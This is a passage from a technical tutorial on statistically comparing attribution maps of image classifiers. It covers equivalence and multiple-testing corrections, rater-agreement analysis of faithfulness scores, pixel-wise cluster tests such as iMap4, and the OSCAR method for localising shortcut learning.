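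In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest difference that doesn't matter, called the margin, before seeing the data. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference is above the negative margin and below the positive one. Both are significant at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

For a claim that two methods' maps are alike, a lower confidence limit on their similarity is more direct. Suppose an average correlation of at least 0.80 counts as alike. With 100 images, an average of 0.84 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the one-sided 95% lower limit is 0.815, which supports the claim. With 25 images and the same average and standard deviation, the limit is 0.79, too low to support it. The similarity between repeated runs of one method can justify the choice of threshold. Reporting how many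 images fall below 0.80 also helps, since the average may hide a group of images on which the methods disagree.

Two methods can perform equally well and still produce different maps. A and C have the same correlation with any symmetric strip, such as (1, 2, 4, 2, 1), but their correlation with each other is −0.73. Aksoy found no significant difference between Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad with integrated gradients in their overlap with skin lesions (p = 0.156). Even if the overlap were proven equal, the two methods might highlight different parts of the lesion.

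*DocXEval* (2026) ranks explanation methods for document models. After a Friedman test, its diagrams use a horizontal bar to connect methods whose average ranks don't differ significantly. Many of the methods share a bar, but this means only that the data aren't enough to distinguish them.

### Many tests at once

Six attribution methods form 15 pairs, and comparing every pair with four measures takes 60 tests. If there were no real differences, about three of the 60 would have a p-value below 0.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 95%. Related measures tend to produce false positives together, so a surprising result may be due to chance even if three measures agree on it.

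The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.0008 for 60 tests. A test on the eight images in the earlier example cannot meet this limit, because its lowest possible p-value is 0.008. At least 12 images are needed. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and finds more real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit.

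Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The study of model scaling uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This procedure suits a broad search for effects to confirm later.

Williamson and colleagues report 24 tests on ImageNet networks without correcting for multiple testing. Thirteen of the 14 significant results have p-values below 0.0001 and would survive Holm's method. The other, for Grad-CAM++ on ConvNeXt, would not, because its p-value of 0.018 is above the threshold of 0.05/11, or 0.0045. Aksoy states that the Wilcoxon tests use Holm's correction, but the p-value of 1.51 × 10⁻⁸³ is too small to be a corrected value for 500 images, so the table probably lists uncorrected values.

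A correction for multiple testing covers only the tests a researcher counts. Trying three ways of handling signs with four smoothing widths creates 12 versions of every test, even if the paper shows just one. The best protection is to name one measure, one preparation and one comparison as primary before calculating any scores, and to label the rest as exploratory.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment that warned about false discoveries. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations, and a standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found apparent brain responses. The paper argues that interpretability research has similar false discoveries, such as plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative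 hypothesis and stating the uncertainty.

### Whether images agree on the ranking

An average over many images can rank methods with high statistical confidence yet poorly predict how they will rank on the next image. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) studied this problem for faithfulness scores in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and made maps of the dataset's 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge detector.

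One score was the average fall in the network's output as the highest-ranked pixels were replaced one after another, up to 100. A variant started with the lowest-ranked pixels, whose replacement should change the output little if the map is good. Another score was the correlation between a pixel's attribution and the change in output when only that pixel changed.

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their analysis from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater who ranks the attribution methods, and measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's α:

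α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an α of 1, and random ones give about 0.

When two methods are compared on a large set of images, α is (2w − 1)², where w is the share of images on which one method beats the other. α is 0.04 if that method wins on 60% of the images, 0.36 if it wins on 80%, and 0.64 if it wins on 90%. With 10,000 images, a win rate of 60% would be highly significant, but predicting that the same method wins on the next image would be right only 60% of the time.

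Researchers often require an α of at least 0.65. The highest α in the study was 0.48, from a comparison that included the edge detector, which ranked consistently low across the images. Without the edge detector, α for the same score was 0.37. Replacing pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered it to 0.13. For the correlation score, α was between 0.04 and 0.18.

The choice of score could also reverse the ranking of the methods. When pixels were replaced with the average colour, gradient times input scored best if the highest-ranked pixels were replaced first, but worst if the lowest-ranked pixels were. Even the edge detector was among the best methods when the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first.

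Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the two versions' scores across images. For every attribution method, images where the network's output fell a lot after the highest-ranked pixels were removed also tended to show a large fall after the lowest-ranked ones were removed, with Spearman correlations from 0.16 to 0.77. A large fall is good in the first version and bad in the second, so a positive correlation means that maps with good scores in one version tend to have bad scores in the other. A likely reason is that the network's output is fragile on some images and falls no matter which pixels are changed.

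The paper cautions that results from one network and one dataset can only show that such scores may be unreliable, not that they always are. A low α matters most to someone who wants to trust the map of a particular image. The average can still be a reasonable guide for choosing one method to use on a large collection.

Later papers made the analysis a routine check. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses α to measure how consistently each score ranks attribution methods, and correlations between scores to find redundant scores. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the networks are trained in order to raise α. Any improvement applies to networks trained that way and may not carry over to an existing network that someone wants to explain.

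*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also checks whether different attribution methods score high and low on the same images, and treats a high correlation as a sign of a consistent score. However, the correlation can be high because some images are easier for every method. A paired test removes this variation between images, so the correlation is of little use in judging which method is better.

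## Comparing maps of different images

Sometimes the maps being compared come from different images. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a network uses the same parts of a chest X-ray for women as for men.

Pixel-wise measures can mislead when the maps come from different images. Suppose a network relies on the beak in two photographs of the same bird, which is at the left edge of one and the right edge of the other. The maps could be strips A and C, which have a correlation of −0.73 even though the network used the same evidence. High agreement, in turn, may only mean that both subjects are centred.

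A researcher can avoid this problem by describing each map with numbers that don't depend on position, by aligning the images to a common frame, or by comparing how models rank broad regions across a set of images.

### Descriptors that need no alignment

Entropy measures how widely a map spreads its importance. If pᵢ is pixel i's share of the total, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Pixels with a share of 0 add nothing to the entropy. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a map with a single nonzero pixel to log₂ n bits for a flat map of n pixels. It is 1.30 bits for A and 0.86 bits for D, which is more concentrated. A flat map of 2ᴴ pixels also has entropy H, so A is about as spread out as a flat map of 2.5 pixels, and D as one of 1.8 pixels.

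The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, runs the other way. With the values sorted so that v₁ is the smallest and vₙ the largest, it is

Gini = Σ (2k − n − 1)vₖ / (n Σ vₖ)

A flat map has a Gini index of 0, and a single bright pixel gives the maximum, (n − 1)/n.

The number of separate regions is the number of connected pieces in the level set at a chosen level. The strip (6, 3, 1, 3, 6) has two regions at level 3 and one at level 1, so a paper needs to state the level. It should also state whether pixels that touch only at a corner count as connected.

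The share of attribution inside the object, or relevance mass, needs an object mask G for each image:

Share inside = (sum of aᵢ over the pixels in G) / (sum of aᵢ over all pixels)

A flat map gives an object a share of the attribution equal to the fraction of the image it covers, so large objects get high shares automatically. If an object covers 30% of the image and gets 60% of the attribution, its share is twice what a flat map would give it.

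| Descriptor | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, in bits | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.86 |
| Gini index | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Regions at half the maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share inside an object in the first two pixels | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 |

A, B and C have the same entropy, Gini index and number of regions. Shuffling a map's pixels doesn't change its entropy or Gini index, so a neat spot on a bird's head and a cloud of random specks can have the same values. Descriptors can therefore show that two maps differ, but not that they are alike. Of these four, only the share inside the object distinguishes A, B and C, and it depends on where the object is in each picture. If the object in C's picture fills the last two pixels, C's share is 0.90, the same as A's.

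Karimzadeh and colleagues reported the entropy and Gini index of the maps when they tested extremal contours. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, integrated gradients had an average entropy of 10.16 and a Gini index of 0.59, compared with 8.88 and 0.86 for the contours. The entropies are consistent with natural logarithms, for which the maximum for a 224×224 map is 10.8.

For a map that is 1 inside a curve and 0 outside, both descriptors depend only on the size of the region. If the region covers a fraction f of an image with n pixels, the entropy is ln(fn) and the Gini index is 1 − f. With the DINO network, the contours have an entropy of 8.56 and a Gini index of 0.90, which both imply a region of about 10% of the image.

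Entropy and the Gini index can also disagree. On the COCO photographs with the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a slightly lower entropy than the contours (8.95 against 8.99), which suggests more concentrated maps, but a much lower Gini index (0.71 against 0.84), which suggests the opposite.

How the maps are prepared also affects the descriptors. Repeating every pixel of A once adds 1 bit to its entropy, while the Gini index stays at 0.60. Subtracting the entropy from its maximum, log₂ n, removes this effect, but dividing the entropy by the maximum doesn't. Smoothing A over three pixels raises its entropy from 1.30 to 1.61 bits. The maps in all groups therefore need the same original resolution and smoothing. With one value per image, the researcher can use an unpaired version of the tests in the previous section.

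### Aligning the images and testing every pixel

Any two faces, brain scans or chest X-rays have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement. In a process called registration, software can shift, rotate and stretch each image until those parts line up. The researcher estimates the transformation from the images and applies it to their attribution maps. Estimating it from the maps would align their bright areas and artificially increase their agreement.

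After registration, a given pixel shows roughly the same part, such as the left eye, in every image. A t-test at each pixel can then compare, say, the maps of 50 women with those of 50 men.

Testing every pixel separately produces many false positives. If the groups don't differ at all, about 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 map will have a p-value below 0.05. Neighboring pixels are correlated, so these false positives tend to form patches that look like real differences. If each map consists of 49 independent cells, each enlarged to 32×32 pixels, two or three cells will be falsely significant on average, and 92% of comparisons will have at least one.

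The Bonferroni limit would be about 0.000001 per pixel, which is far too strict when neighbouring pixels carry almost the same information. Four other corrections are common.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the pixels it marks as significant. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/50,176, and marks the k pixels with the smallest p-values as significant. If 2,000 pixels pass, we should expect up to 100 of them to be false positives, but we can't tell which, and they may all lie in one patch.

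The maximum-statistic method limits the chance of finding even one falsely significant pixel. The researcher shuffles the group labels among the images, repeats the test at every pixel and records the largest statistic in the map. After a thousand shuffles, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the significance threshold for the real map. Shuffling moves whole maps between groups, which preserves their spatial autocorrelation, so the threshold is lower for smooth maps than for noisy ones.

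Cluster-based permutation uses the same shuffles but tests groups of pixels. It selects pixels whose p-values are below an initial threshold, such as 0.05, and joins neighbouring ones into clusters. A cluster in the unshuffled data is significant if it is larger than the largest cluster in at least 95% of the shuffles. This method is good at detecting weak differences over a broad area, but it can miss a strong difference in a tiny one.

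Random field theory replaces the shuffles with a formula. The formula uses the estimated smoothness of the map of test statistics to calculate the peak height that chance alone would reach in only 5% of such maps. This is fast, but it assumes smooth maps with roughly normal values.

A study may need more than one correction for multiple comparisons. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well pairs of language models predict brain activity, using Benjamini–Hochberg to correct across the three pairs of models and cluster-based permutation to correct across the points on the cortex.

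### iMap as a worked procedure

iMap is a free toolbox that finds where two groups' fixation maps differ. Its history shows how a pixel-wise test can go wrong. The first two versions took their limits from random field theory. McManus (2013), in *IMap and IMap2 Produce Erroneous Statistical Maps of Eye-Movement Differences*, checked them by dividing participants into two groups at random, so that only chance could separate the groups. The program reported significant differences every time.

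iMap's developers defended it in *An appropriate use of iMap produces correct statistical results* (Miellet, Lao and Caldara, 2014), but they conceded the main fault. The old versions first averaged the observers' maps, then judged a difference at one pixel against the variation between pixels instead of the variation between observers. If one observer in ten stared at a spot and the others ignored it, the average map could have a significant peak there.

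Miellet and colleagues argue that users should have extracted each observer's looking time from the marked areas and tested it separately. But the program had chosen those areas because the same data showed a large difference there, so the second test was biased towards finding one. They acknowledge this risk and say they have since added a check that splits the data in half. They also object that McManus's corrected version needed at least 100 simulated participants with 1,000 fixations each to detect a real difference. That would be a serious loss of power, but a test that finds differences between random groups is still unsound.

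The current method appears in Lao, Miellet and colleagues (2016), in *iMap4*. Its cluster test has six steps:

1. Place the duration of each fixation at its position in the image and blur the result, by default with a Gaussian whose width at half its height is 1° of visual angle.
2. Fit a mixed-effects model at every pixel, with the experimental conditions as fixed effects and the observers as a random effect.
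3. Calculate an F statistic at every pixel for the difference of interest, and join neighbouring pixels with p ≤ 0.05 into clusters.
4. Subtract the average of each condition from the data, so that no true difference remains.
5. Draw observers at random with replacement, repeat the test and record the largest cluster, measured by its area, the sum of its F values or their average. Do this many times.
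6. Keep the real clusters that exceed the 95th percentile of these largest clusters.

To adapt the procedure, a researcher would start from aligned attribution maps instead of fixations and treat images, or patients with several images each, as the observers.

Lao and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate on face-viewing data from 134 people after removing all average differences between conditions. Over 1,000 random draws with samples of 8 to 64 people, the cluster test gave a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. They also report a rate below 5% for a maximum-statistic test, but that rate is the share of false pixels, not the share of runs with any false pixel. In a 224×224 map, a share just under 5% would allow about 2,500 false pixels, so this check provides little evidence that the method controls the chance of getting any false pixel in a run.

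In a simulation with known effects, iMap4 found most of the effects and reported none where no relation existed, but it missed the weakest. None of these checks used attribution maps. Anyone who adapts the method can repeat McManus's check by splitting one group of images at random many times and counting how many splits give a significant result, which should be about 5%.

### What a significant cluster means

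A significant cluster shows that the groups differ somewhere inside it, but not necessarily at every pixel, because each pixel only had to pass the uncorrected limit of 0.05. The correction applies to the cluster as a whole, so the border has no significance level of its own.

The border also depends on the analysis. A stricter first limit shrinks the cluster, and smoothing spreads a difference into neighbouring pixels. Using more images enlarges the cluster, even if the true difference stays the same. Suppose the difference is a Gaussian hill with a width σ of 10 pixels and a peak of one standard deviation. The table gives the radius within which the expected t is above 2, roughly the 5% limit.

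| Images per group | Radius, in pixels |
|---|---|
| 20 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 15.9 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 |

The outline of a significant cluster marks where the evidence passes a threshold. It can look like a contour line of an attribution map, which marks where importance passes a threshold. The maximum-statistic test is more suitable for claims about a particular pixel, although smoothing still blurs the location.

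### Region profiles: OSCAR

Aligned images also make it possible to compare models by the regions they usually rank highest. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to look for shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For example, if nearly all the blond people in a training set are women, a network may learn to recognise blond hair partly from women's faces.

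Their method, OSCAR, needs three networks. The test model is the one under examination. The baseline model learns the same task from data in which men and women are balanced, and the attribute model learns to predict sex. The procedure is as follows:

1. Make an attribution map of every test image with each network. The main experiments use Grad-CAM.
2. Cut all the maps into the same regions, using a grid, superpixels that follow the average edges of the images, or an anatomical atlas.
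3. Average the attribution in each region and rank the regions within each image.
4. Take each region's median rank over all the images. The list of medians is the network's profile.
5. Calculate the correlation between the profiles of the test model and the attribute model.
6. Calculate it again after removing what the baseline's profile can explain. This is the partial correlation.
7. Shuffle the regions 10,000 times for a p-value, and resample the images 10,000 times for a confidence interval.

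If T, S and B are the profiles of the test, attribute and baseline models, and r is the Pearson correlation, the partial correlation is

r(T,S | B) = (r(T,S) − r(T,B) × r(S,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(S,B)²))

In this example, the test model's map T and the attribute model's map S correlate with the baseline map B at r(T,B) = 0.7 and r(S,B) = 0.6. If the correlation between T and S is 0.42, their partial correlation controlling for B is 0, because the baseline accounts for all of it. A correlation of 0.8 gives a partial correlation of 0.67, so the test model shares a pattern with the attribute model that the baseline lacks.

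Achara and colleagues tried the method on photographs of faces (CelebA), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and brain scans (ADNI). They trained the test models on heavily skewed data. The CelebA training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The CheXpert set had the same imbalance between sex and pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. In the ADNI set, nearly all the scans with Alzheimer's disease came from men and nearly all the healthy ones from women.

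| Images | Task | Network | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 |
| CelebA | blond hair | InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | pleural effusion | ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 |
| CheXpert | pleural effusion | InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease | 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 |

The ranges cover two grids and two sets of superpixels, so the choice of regions changed the result by at most 0.04. The brain scans have one value because only the 95-region atlas applied to them. The pairwise and partial correlations also changed little when Achara and colleagues retrained the networks with different random seeds.

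As more blond men, women with other hair colours and the corresponding X-rays were added, the partial correlations fell. The plain correlations changed less, and for CheXpert hardly at all. Another common test, predicting sex from a network's internal features, didn't separate the models either. On CelebA, the AUC was 0.972 for the balanced ResNet-50 and 0.982 for the skewed one, so a network can evidently encode sex without relying on it for the task.

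The p-values are less reliable than the correlations, because shuffling the regions ignores spatial autocorrelation. Achara and colleagues attribute the smaller p-values of grids to a larger number of effectively independent regions, but a Grad-CAM map that starts as a 7×7 grid has at most 49 independent values, however finely the researcher divides it. Resampling the images doesn't fix this, because two unrelated profiles can both be stable and still resemble each other by chance. The main results are strong enough to remain significant, since a partial correlation of 0.76 would have a p-value of about 0.02 even with only ten independent regions, but values near 0 are harder to judge.

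A partial correlation also does not show how large the pattern it describes is. On CelebA, it became negative as the training data approached balance, which Achara and colleagues interpret as evidence that the shortcut is confined to particular parts of the face. But a test model trained on nearly balanced data may have almost the same profile as the baseline, and the formula then magnifies the small remaining difference. For example, if r(T,B) = 0.999, r(S,B) = 0.50 and r(T,S) = 0.47, the partial correlation is −0.76, although the baseline explains 99.8% of the variance in the test model's profile. Reporting r(T,B) beside the partial correlation would reveal such cases.

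An intervention provides more direct evidence that the regions matter. OSCAR can split the partial correlation into each region's contribution. Achara and colleagues used these contributions to reweight the last feature maps of the skewed networks, without retraining, and then measured accuracy for whichever of the four combinations of sex and label had the lowest accuracy.

| Images | Network | Before | After | With shifted weights |
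|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| CelebA | InceptionV3 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| CheXpert | InceptionV3 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The last column averages ten controls in which the same weights were in the wrong places. The large gain for the ResNet-50 on CelebA is good evidence that OSCAR found regions that the network misused. The X-ray results offer little such evidence. Achara and colleagues suggest that the X-ray shortcut is spread over the image and that the effusion varies in position.

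Weaknesses in the attribution maps also affect this method. With a VGG network, the correlations were more stable across seeds for LRP than for Grad-CAM, while the reverse was true for MobileNetV3. If the baseline model also uses the shortcut, the partial correlation removes part of what the researcher is looking for. Even if two networks rank the regions the same way, they may use different features within them.

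OSCAR also requires the images to have comparable layouts. Achara and colleagues cropped the photographs to the face and registered the brain scans to the atlas, but they haven't yet measured how much misalignment the method tolerates.

Even with perfect alignment, the median can hide a cue that appears in only some of the images. Suppose a network produces strip A for half the images and strip C for the other half. With 1 as the highest rank, the median ranks are (2.75, 3.25, 3, 3.25, 2.75), an almost flat profile that resembles neither strip.

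### Clustering maps to find recurring patterns

Clustering handles this example better. The researcher reduces all the maps to a common size, calculates the distance between every pair and uses an algorithm to group maps that are close together. A and C would form separate groups, and the researcher might then see what the images in each group have in common. This can work even for unaligned photographs if the cue has a fixed position, such as a label in one corner.

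Achara and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Lapuschkin and others clustered attribution maps in this way. The clustering revealed "Clever Hans" predictors, networks that reach the right answer through a spurious cue, even though no one had specified suspicious features in advance. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

Most clustering algorithms return groups even if the maps have no distinct patterns, so the researcher should check whether the same groups appear in another sample of images. A pixel-wise test between the groups can't replace this check, because the algorithm has already separated the maps by their differences. For example, *Idiosyncratic fixation patterns generalize across dynamic and static facial expression recognition* grouped observers by their fixation patterns and then compared the groups'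 fixation maps with iMap4. This comparison can show where the groups look differently, but its p-values can't confirm that the groups are real. For attribution maps, the researcher can define the groups on half the images, assign each remaining image to the nearest group, and check whether the images in each group share a cue that wasn't used in the clustering.
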